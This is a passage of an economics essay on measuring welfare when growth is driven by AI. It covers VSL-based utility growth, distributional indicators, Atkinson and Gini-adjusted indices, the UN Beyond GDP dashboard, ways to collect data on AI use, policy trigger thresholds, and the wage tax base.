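A saver might also die before she can spend her savings. Trammell and Jones assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay survivors a higher return that exactly offsets this risk. Without annuities, estimated utility growth would be about one percentage point a year higher.

Take a country where the VSL grows 4% a year and time preference is 1%.

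| Interest rate | Yearly change in the value of a dollar | Yearly growth in lifetime utility | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1% | 3% | +34% |
| 6% | −5% | −1% | −10% |

At an interest rate of 6%, the value of a dollar falls faster than people's willingness to pay for safety grows. If an AI boom pushed interest rates that high, the VSL would have to grow by more than 5% a year for the formula to show any improvement.

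The formula uses the VSL and the interest rate in current prices, so it needs no deflator. If inflation adds three points to both the VSL's growth rate and the interest rate, the two effects cancel. The formula also allows the link between spending and utility to change every year, so new medicines, cleaner air or a safer city can raise the result by raising what people will pay to stay alive. Trammell and Jones mention Nathan Rothschild, who was probably the richest man in the world when he died of an infection in 1836. A measure based on consumption would rank him far above most people alive today, even though he could not buy an antibiotic at any price.

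### The US estimate since 1940

For 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones use VSL estimates that the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn made for each decade from census data on wages and job risks. They connect these to the US government's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. They set the rate of time preference at 1%. For the interest rate, they add one percentage point to the yield on Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt, because investors accept a lower return on these safe, easily sold assets.

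| Period | VSL growth per year | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. A second calculation, which assumes the VSL rose in proportion to income, puts the increase at about fivefold. Trammell and Jones say in the published abstract that utility may have risen more than fivefold. The conventional method, which applies a fixed formula with diminishing returns to growth in real consumption, gives only about a doubling.

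All of the sevenfold gain came before 1980. Utility was almost nine times its 1940 level by then, and it fell by about a fifth over the next 44 years. The fall is more likely to come from a break in the data than from life in the United States getting worse as the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone arrived. Costa and Kahn studied men aged 18 to 30, whereas the government's figure covers people of all ages and both sexes. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier post on the same method, Trammell doubted that much could be learned from joining the two. The break also weakens the sevenfold figure.

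The choice of interest rate matters even more. Raising the rate by one percentage point lowers utility growth by one point a year, which divides the total gain over 84 years by about 2.3. The figures below use the calculation in which the VSL follows income.

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024, as a multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
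| Plus 3 points | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

Adding two percentage points to the interest rate instead of one brings the result close to the conventional doubling. Adding four implies that Americans' lives are worth less than half as much to them as in 1940, which is hard to believe. Many households earn or pay far more than the Treasury bill rate, so a higher rate isn't unreasonable. Raising the rate of time preference from 1% to 2% would have the opposite effect, multiplying the gain by 2.3.

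Allowing for risk could move the estimate further. To explain why shares have paid so much more than safe assets, the value of a dollar has to swing widely between good and bad times, and estimates of that kind can turn utility growth negative. Trammell and Jones were still working on this problem in March 2026. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes them calling the calculation "just suggestive". The gap between a fivefold and a twofold gain is a reason to doubt the conventional figure, but the evidence is too weak to replace it with another number.

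### How well wages reveal the value of life

The method relies on changes in the VSL over time, which are hard to estimate. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) estimated the VSL in Taiwan for every year from 1982 to 1997, using the wages of more than 10,000 workers a year and the death rates in 26 industries. The estimate rose about fivefold over the period, from less than $1 million to between $5 million and $7 million. If noise alone moved it from $5 million to $7 million within three years, the formula would show lifetime utility growing by more than 10% a year.

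The long-run trend may also be biased. The estimated VSL rose fivefold while household earnings rose only 60%, which would mean that people value safety far more as they get richer. But workers choose their jobs, and the risk they accept affects the VSL that researchers calculate for them. When Hammitt and colleagues allowed for this, they found that a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by only about 7% to 9%. They consider Costa and Kahn's estimates vulnerable to the same bias, which makes the sevenfold gain look too high. The estimate of a fivefold gain avoids the problem by assuming that the VSL rises exactly as fast as income, but it relies less on how people's own choices show they value their lives.

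Dorman and Boden (2023), in *Risk without reward*, call higher pay for dangerous work a myth. If they are right, wage differences between safe and dangerous jobs are poor evidence of what workers would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Hammitt and colleagues, however, found that wages in Taiwan were 1% to 7% higher for each additional death per 10,000 workers. They could measure risk only by industry, so some of that difference may exist because those industries pay more for other reasons.

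Trammell and Jones hope that benefits of AI which GDP misses will show up as increases in the value of a statistical life (VSL). Official US figures can't show this, because the government doesn't re-estimate them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has analysts adjust a 2012 value of $9.1 million for inflation and real income, which gives $14.2 million for 2025. If free AI tools helped people avoid illness and enjoy their lives more without changing their incomes, the official VSL would not rise as a result. Only new studies of what people pay for safety could detect the gain.

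### Changing attitudes to death

The formula measures how much better people think it is to be alive than dead, so the result can rise without life improving. Suppose life is worth 1,000 units of utility to someone who believes that death leads to an afterlife worth 300. By her estimate, she would lose 700 by dying. If she stops believing in the afterlife, that loss rises to 1,000, and the formula shows a gain of 43% even though her life is no better.

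Trammell and Jones acknowledge this and add that people might also want to live longer for the sake of others. Beliefs about risk have a similar effect. If coal miners learned that their work was more dangerous than they had thought, they would demand higher pay, and the VSL would rise.

*The Rising Premium of Life*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a change in attitudes did take place. According to *The Rising Premium of Life, Part 2*, income alone can't explain why people now avoid risks even when caution has no downside. For example, richer parents in 1970 let their children roam more freely than poorer parents do today. The essay guesses that income explains 10% to 40% of such changes, and it acknowledges that its case relies on a few old wage studies. It also treats as a serious possibility that people have become more cautious about everything, including money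 and relationships. Either explanation would make part of the rise in the VSL a change in taste. This matters less over five or ten years than over eight decades, since attitudes to death probably change slowly, but the VSL is noisiest over short periods.

### Estimates for each income group

A single national value of a statistical life (VSL) can't show who gains. Suppose that in the example economy, the VSL in year 0 is 5,000 for members of the nine households and 30,000 for members of the richest. It grows 2% a year for the nine and 6% for the richest. The rate of time preference is 1% and the interest rate is 2%.

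| | VSL, year 0 | VSL, year 5 | Gain in lifetime utility over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine households | 5,000 | 5,520 | 5% |
| Richest household | 30,000 | 40,147 | 28% |
| Average of all ten | 7,500 | 8,983 | 14% |

The average suggests a gain almost three times as large as nine out of ten households experienced. The richest household influences the average more because its VSL is six times as high.

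Separate estimates for each group would fix this, as long as analysts compare growth rates rather than levels. A rich person's VSL is higher partly because a dollar is worth less to them. If two people value their lives equally, but a dollar is worth six times as much to the poorer one, the poorer person's VSL is a sixth of the other's. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2015), in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously*, likewise argue that differences in VSL between income groups don't show that people value their own lives differently. Analysts would also need to hold age constant. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, finds that the VSL rises and then falls over a lifetime, while reported happiness falls and then rises, so an aging workforce could change a group's average even if living standards stayed the same.

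Estimating a group's VSL from its income would only repeat what distributional accounts already show. Such an estimate would apply percentages like those in a US study cited by Hammitt and colleagues, where a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by about 22% in the poorest tenth of workers and 12% in the richest. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking people directly what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Researchers ran one such survey in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and repeated it in 2016. A statistical agency could survey a large sample from each fifth of households every few years.

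The interest rate would still be a problem for poorer households. Someone with a time preference of 1% who carries a credit card balance at 20% is acting as if a dollar will be worth about 19% less to her next year. Her VSL would have to grow by more than about 19% a year for the formula to show any gain. But she may be borrowing because she is short of cash this month, or because she is much less patient than the formula assumes, and it would be hard to tell which from her card statement or a survey about risk.

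## Choosing indicators and reading them together

The example economy now has a figure for each step between GDP and what most of its households get.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,400 | 40% |
| Net domestic product (after depreciation) | 840 | 1,060 | 26% |
| Net national income (after income paid abroad) | 840 | 1,000 | 19% |
| Nine households' income | 495 | 556.5 | 12% |
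| Nine households' consumption | 480 | 525 | 9% |
| – at the prices they pay | 480 | 500 | 4% |
| – with free AI services added | 480 | 520 | 8% |

Subtracting depreciation and income that goes to foreign owners lowers the growth rate from 40% to 19%. That is more than half of the fall from 40% to 4%, so a report that looked only at inequality among residents would miss most of the gap.

All the later figures depend on assumptions. With depreciation of 400 in year 5 instead of 340, the nine households' income would grow 9% instead of 12%. Different assumptions about who owns the capital or what free services are worth would move their figures to between 4% and 18%. An analyst should publish these ranges, but none of them comes near 40%, so the main conclusion is much firmer than any single figure.

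### Four paths

A government can't follow every figure closely, and some add little once others are known. One way to choose is to invent economies with known outcomes and check which indicators differ between them. The four paths below all start from year 0 of the example and last five years. For simplicity, they have no foreign owners and constant prices.

- Shared: GDP, pay, profits and everyone's consumption all grow 40%.
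- Owners: GDP, national income and total consumption grow 40%, but pay stays at 540. The richest household receives the whole increase.
- Reinvestment: GDP grows 40% because AI firms buy machines from each other. Gross investment rises from 220 to 620 and depreciation from 160 to 400. Pay and consumption don't change, and the additional profit belongs to the richest household, whose companies keep it.
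- Free services: everything in the accounts grows only 5%, but the nine households get free AI services that are worth 120 a year to them.

| Growth over five years | Shared | Owners | Reinvestment | Free services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Net national income | 40% | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| Workers' pay | 40% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Nine households' income | 40% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
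| Total household consumption | 40% | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Nine households' consumption | 40% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| – with free services added | 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Labor share of net national income in year 5 (year 0: 64%) | 64% | 46% | 54% | 64% |

Total consumption and the nine households' consumption together distinguish all four paths, which no single row does. Both grow by 40% on the shared path and by 5% on the free-services path. On the owners path, total consumption grows by 40% but the nine households' consumption doesn't grow. On the reinvestment path, neither grows.

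Total household consumption and the consumption of households outside the richest tenth are the smallest set of measures that separates these four paths, but on those measures two of the paths would look the same as stagnant or slow-growing economies. An economy that has stopped growing would show 0% on both, like the reinvestment path, and GDP distinguishes the two. An ordinary slow economy would show 5% on both, like the free-services path, and only an estimate of the value of free services distinguishes them. The practical minimum is therefore four figures: GDP, total household consumption, the consumption of households outside the richest tenth, and the value of free services.

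The combination of GDP and labor share is also different on each path, but only by coincidence. If the machines on the reinvestment path lasted longer and depreciation were 224, as on the owners path, the labor share would be 46% on both paths.

Income is a weaker substitute for consumption. Suppose the nine households on the reinvestment path owned 30% of the additional profit through their pension funds. Their national income would grow by 10%, even though the companies paid out nothing and the households consumed the same amount as before. They might benefit later, but an analyst with only income data would conclude that the gains had already reached them. Net national income is still worth reporting as a fifth figure because it shows how much residents are setting aside.

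### Lag, coverage, revisions and gaming

Unfortunately, the most useful of these figures is also among the slowest. The table compares the US versions.

| Indicator | First figure | Main gap | Revisions | Easiest way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1 month after the quarter | Free services, who gains | Within months, then yearly | Moving intellectual property between countries |
| Net national income | About 2 months after the quarter | Who gains | Yearly, and when asset lives change | Assuming longer asset lives |
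| Total consumption | 1 month after the month | Free services, who consumes | Within months, then yearly | Handouts that the government pays for with debt |
| Labor share | 1–2 months after the quarter | Some self-employment and stock pay | 0.4 points for one quarter of 2026 | Turning employees into contractors |
| Income by fifth | 1 month after the year in principle, 5 in 2026 | Retained profits | Every earlier year, at each release | Keeping profits inside companies |
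| Consumption by income group | More than 2 years after the year | Spending by the very rich | Method still changing | Hard to distort, easy to mismeasure |
| Value of free AI services | Irregular surveys | People who don't use AI | Total depends heavily on method | Choosing the highest cutoff |

Data on total consumption are available quickly. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, June 2026* (2026) came out on July 30, thirty days after the month ended. It also reports the saving rate, which indicates whether spending can last. The rate was only 2.7% of disposable income in June.

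The joint BEA and BLS figures on consumption by income group end in 2023. Until newer ones arrive, the best substitute is BEA's nowcast of income for each fifth of households. This is reasonable as long as poorer households own few shares, because retained profits then matter little to them and their income and consumption usually move together. BEA revises all previous years with every release, so analysts should compare growth rates from the same release, not this year's figure with one saved last year.

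The Atlanta Fed's well-known monthly figure for the median change in workers' hourly pay over twelve months is a weaker indicator than it looks. Blanchet and colleagues point out that it leaves out people without work and can't track the top 5% of earners, because the data stop at $150,000 a year. If many low-paid people lost their jobs to AI, the figure could rise, since it would count only those who kept working.

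Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI are even easier to distort. According to *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026), the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 4,247 of these job cuts in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025. The 2023 figure covers only part of the year because the firm introduced the category in May. The firm counts announced cuts, and employers choose which reason to give. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears a tax on automation may avoid mentioning AI.

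Official statistics also contain mistakes. A notice on the Census Bureau's *Income Inequality Down Due to Drops in Real Incomes at the Middle* (2023) reports that BLS replaced poverty thresholds for 2019–2024 in July 2026 after finding coding errors, and that the Census Bureau then had to recalculate its poverty rates. A benefit tied to one of those rates would have been based on wrong numbers for years, which is a good reason not to tie any policy to a single series.

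### The Atkinson index

GDP is easier to remember than a set of four or five figures, so several economists have tried to combine growth and inequality into one number.

The Atkinson index, named after the British economist Anthony Atkinson, starts by asking how much income everyone would need, if all had the same amount, for society to be as well off as it is now. If inequality does any harm, this equal amount is smaller than the average. The index is the gap between the two as a fraction of the average:

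*A* = 1 − *y*ₑ / *ȳ*,

where *ȳ* is average income and *y*ₑ is the equal amount. The equal amount depends on a number ε, called inequality aversion, that the analyst has to choose:

*y*ₑ = [average of *y*^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

When ε is 1, this formula doesn't work, and *y*ₑ is the geometric mean instead. For ten households, that means multiplying the ten incomes together and taking the tenth root.

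In year 0 of the example economy, nine households have about 55 each and the richest has 345. The average is 84 and the geometric mean is 66.1, so *A* is 1 − 66.1/84, or 0.21. In year 5, the nine have 61.8 each and the richest has 443.5. The average is 100, the geometric mean is 75.3 and *A* is 0.25. Inequality has risen, but the equal amount still grew 14%, from 66.1 to 75.3. That 14% is a usable single figure for growth that counts everyone, and it falls between the 19% growth in average income and the 12% growth for the nine households.

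The result depends on ε.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Value of a dollar to a poorer household, relative to the richest, in year 0 | Growth in the equal amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 14% |
| 2 | 39 | 13% |

No data can determine the right value of ε, because it expresses how much more a dollar should count when it goes to somebody poorer. The choice makes only a modest difference in this economy, where any value from 0.5 up gives between 12% and 16%. It would matter much more on the owners path, where the average grows 40% and most households gain nothing.

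### Kandasamy's Gini-adjusted GDP

Kandasamy proposes a simpler index for monitoring the effects of automation, which anyone can calculate from published data. It uses the Gini coefficient *G*, which is 0 when everybody has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. The index is

(1 − *G*) × GDP per person / consumer prices,

divided by its own value in 2010. A result above 1 is supposed to mean that prosperity has improved since then. Applied to the G7 countries, it lies below GDP per person throughout, and the gap widens in all seven after 2022. Kandasamy is careful to say that this coincides with the spread of generative AI but doesn't prove that AI caused it.

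The index has a serious flaw: it removes inflation twice. It uses GDP in constant prices, which already excludes inflation, and then divides by consumer prices. In a country where nothing changed except that prices rose 2% a year, the index would fall to 0.82 within ten years. Kandasamy replies, correctly, that GDP and consumer prices cover different baskets of goods and that households care about the second, but the way to allow for this is to divide GDP at *current* prices by consumer prices. Kandasamy lists this version as a check for later and expects it to make little difference.

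Based on the paper's own data, inflation seems to have lowered the index much more than inequality did. US consumer prices rose 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which by itself lowers the index by a fifth. The US Gini coefficient rose from 40.0 to 41.8 over a longer period, which lowers it by 3%. A surge in inflation would have widened the gap after 2022 even if inequality had not changed.

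The flaw also makes the index less reliable as a warning. Kandasamy gives 0.85 as a "purely indicative" example of a danger level and projects that the G7 average could reach it by the early 2030s if governments don't act. That projection assumes 3% inflation, which cuts the index by 26% over a decade, while the assumed rise in inequality cuts it by only 2% or 3%.

Even without the second inflation adjustment, the index still has the more basic problem of starting from GDP. In the example, where prices don't change, the index grows 33%, nearly three times as fast as the nine households' income. Multiplying net national income by 1 − *G* instead gives growth of 13%, close to the Atkinson result. The choice of starting total therefore matters far more than the choice between the two inequality measures.

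Neither approach can separate the four paths.

| Growth over five years | Shared | Owners | Reinvestment | Free services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP × (1 − *G*) | 40% | 6% | 21% | 5% |
| Income adjusted with the Atkinson index (ε = 1) | 40% | 7% | 4% | 5% |

The Gini-adjusted index ranks the reinvestment path second, although nobody on that path consumes more than before. The Atkinson version gives 7% for an economy where one household takes everything, 4% for one that produces only machines, and 5% for one where most people are much better off. A minister who saw only this number could not tell which problem to work on, or whether there was one.

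An inequality index can also improve because some people's incomes fall. The Census Bureau reported that US income inequality fell in 2022 for the first time since 2007, mainly because real incomes dropped in the middle and at the top. Johnston argues that incomes in the comfortable middle influence the Gini coefficient too strongly.

### The United Nations dashboard

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 separate indicators, ranging from household disposable income to air pollution, loneliness and deaths in conflict. The group accepts that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others worsen. It also recommends developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any.

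The report describes two possible headline figures. One adjusts disposable income per person for inequality, comparing each country with a fixed world benchmark. It is readily available and close to the 13% and 14% calculated above. The other subtracts a penalty from that figure wherever health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of its benchmark. It is hard to decide how large the penalties should be. Researchers have evidence on how much income people would trade for a longer life, but the group found no comparable estimates for most other dimensions. The UN's Human Development Index avoids this question by giving each dimension equal weight.

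The 31 indicators include disposable income, the Gini coefficient and the top 1%'s share of wealth, which should be enough to separate the shared path from the owners path. But they don't include household consumption or free services, so benefits on the free-services path could appear only indirectly, for example if people spent less time on unpaid housework or became more satisfied with their lives. On the reinvestment path, the stock of produced capital would rise, which the dashboard counts as a gain in sustainability whether or not the machines ever make anything for households. Several indicators also arrive two to four years late.

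Governments have not settled the question either. According to the United Nations (2026), a September paper summarizing more than 160 submissions found that some favored no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to a General Assembly resolution. Meanwhile, Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and Britain's Treasury already uses 59 indicators of well-being in its guidance on public spending.

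The best argument for a single index is political. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the UN report and found several writers who think policymakers will keep using GDP until somebody offers an equally simple alternative. Others think a single figure would defeat the purpose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) supports this objection on principle, arguing that some losses should not be offset by gains elsewhere once they pass a critical threshold. An index that added cheap entertainment and subtracted hunger would let more entertainment offset more hunger.

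For AI-driven growth, a short dashboard seems better than an index or a list of 31 indicators. Four or five numbers are few enough to print next to GDP, and each one measures a different problem. If a newspaper insists on one number, it should be the growth in consumption of households outside the richest tenth, adjusted for the prices they pay. That figure is easier to explain than an Atkinson index and doesn't require choosing ε. But it ignores differences within the nine-tenths, so gains in the middle can hide a fall in the poorest households' consumption.

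### Who could supply the missing data

The set of indicators has three important gaps. Data on consumption by income group come too late, nobody regularly measures the value of free services using real payments, and no statistics link firms' use of AI to pay and profits at those firms. A satellite account for AI would help fill the last gap, but it would take years to build.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" as a quicker way to start. AI providers already count the tokens, or pieces of text, that their models process, because they bill customers by the token. Under the proposal, providers would convert these counts to a common unit, remove personal details, and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would write the rules. Firms that use AI would not have to fill in any forms.

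The index would fill a gap in the surveys. The Census Bureau's business survey records whether firms use AI, and Brookings reports that more than 35% do in the information sector and about 10% to 15% in manufacturing and retail. The survey doesn't measure how much they use it. Gallup's panel of workers found that nearly 26% used AI at least several times a week in late 2025 and another 19% used it less often, but the panel can't show how their employers' output changed.

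Token counts are a poor measure of benefit. Korinek and McKelvey found that AI answers have been getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so the index could more than double in a year without anyone asking another question. Agents that call other agents would raise it further. The index would miss firms that run open models on their own computers, and token use could grow equally fast on all four paths. The index would be most useful for showing statisticians which industries are adopting AI fastest, and so where to look for changes in pay and prices.

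For the longer term, Brookings wants task-level questions in labor surveys and questions about AI in the American Time Use Survey, which could improve estimates of what free services are worth. It also wants statisticians to count costs that GDP misses, such as lost privacy and greater exposure to hacking. A report that lists the value of free AI services next to GDP should also list the harm they do.

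Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a US advocacy group, focuses on existing data. It suggests making several federal sources faster and more detailed and supplementing them with private data. These sources include the official list of occupations and the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

AI companies could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework, supports requiring AI developers, itself included, to report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers. It already publishes an index based on use of its model, Claude, but acknowledges that data from one company is incomplete. Reporting rules would have to cover all large developers and use the same definitions, because each developer has an interest in looking useful to customers and harmless to regulators. The most valuable items would be sales by type of buyer and the number of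 free users by income group, neither of which reveals much about any one customer.

These measures also need funding, and Anthropic calls for larger budgets for statistical agencies and lasting funds for surveys about AI. Money would probably do the most good in unglamorous work, such as enlarging the sample for the consumer spending survey or running a yearly experiment in which people are actually paid to give up AI for a month. Outside pressure can change what agencies publish. Equitable Growth campaigned for years for BEA to publish growth by income group, and BEA now does.

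### Thresholds and false alarms

A finance ministry would want to know in advance which figures should make it act. Anthropic's framework uses the unemployment rate, with one set of policies for about 5% and another, including longer unemployment benefits, for about 10%. The unemployment rate is available quickly, familiar and hard to manipulate. But if all the gains went to owners, everybody could keep their job at the same pay and the unemployment rate would not change. Because of this risk, the framework also suggests watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share.

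Triggers can also be too slow. Since 1970, a US program has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that it often starts late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

Faster figures bring more false alarms. Blanchet and colleagues' method correctly identifies whether a group's income is rising or falling about 80% to 90% of the time. Suppose the income of the poorer half falls in 10 quarters out of 100, and the method is right 85% of the time whether income rises or falls. It would report a fall in about 22 quarters, and in 13 or 14 of those income would not have fallen.

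| | Income really falls (10 quarters) | Income doesn't fall (90 quarters) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after one bad reading | 8.5 | 13.5 | 61% |
| Alarm after two bad readings in a row | 7.2 | 2.0 | 22% |

Most of the alarms in the first row are false because bad quarters are rare. Waiting for a second reading removes most of the false alarms, but it delays the warning by three months and misses a few more real falls. The figures in the second row are too optimistic because they assume that errors in consecutive quarters are unrelated and that real falls last long enough to appear twice. The method updates capital ownership only once a year, so an error in one quarter will probably recur in the next.

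A sensible rule is to use fast data only for policies the government can easily undo. Monthly and quarterly figures could start temporary help, such as longer unemployment benefits, which ends when the figures recover. Permanent changes, such as a new tax on capital, should wait for the slower data on consumption by income group. The ministry could set the threshold by checking how often it would have triggered an alarm in 2004–2023, the years those data cover, and raising it until there were few alarms outside recessions. It should ignore movements smaller than a normal revision, such as a fall of 0.4 points in the US labor share in a single quarter.

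The figures would also help the ministry choose a policy. On the owners path, the right response is redistribution, and there is plenty of income to redistribute. On the reinvestment path, the first concern is whether the machines will earn back their cost, and a large cash transfer could push up prices if the economy's capacity is tied up in making more machines. On the free-services path, 5% GDP growth would look like a reason for stimulus even though most people are doing well.

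### The wage tax base

Taxes on wages also fund most of what governments do. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to a Brookings article. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that transformative AI could gradually erode the two main things modern governments tax, labor income and human consumption. They find that consumption taxes may work as the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers. The four paths show when consumption taxes would be enough. The table gives the growth in revenue from each kind of tax if its rate stays the same.

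| Growth in revenue over five years | Shared | Owners | Reinvestment | Free services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on pay | 40% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Tax on consumption | 40% | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Tax on capital income | 40% | 112% | 53% | 5% |

On the owners path, a consumption tax replaces the lost wage tax revenue, because the richest household spends much of its gain. On the reinvestment path, only a tax on capital income brings in more, and only if it covers profits that companies keep. On the free-services path, no tax replaces the lost revenue, because a government can't collect a share of something that has no price.

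The think tank ITIF (2026) considers the danger exaggerated. It calculates that the US labor share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for tax revenue to fall, and that ordinary growth would make up the loss a year later. By its figures, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. The BLS labor share for businesses has fallen faster since 2000, by about 0.4 points a year, but that is far too slow to cut revenue while the economy grows.

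The example economy supports ITIF's arithmetic. If its government taxes pay at 30% and residents' capital income at 15%, revenue rises from 207 to 235.5, or by 14%, even though the labor share falls sharply. But as a share of GDP, revenue falls from 20.7% to 16.8%, which would worry a finance ministry that plans spending as a share of GDP.

Most of that fall comes from dividing revenue by the wrong total. As a share of net national income, revenue falls only from 24.6% to 23.6%. This smaller fall occurs because 7.3 points of national income moved from pay to capital, which is taxed at a rate 15 percentage points lower. Each point that moves reduces revenue by 0.15 points.

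Whether the government can afford that depends on what it has to pay for. If its main cost is the pay of teachers and nurses, and their pay grows 6% like everyone else's, a 14% rise in revenue is more than enough. If thousands of people lose their jobs and need support, it may not be enough.
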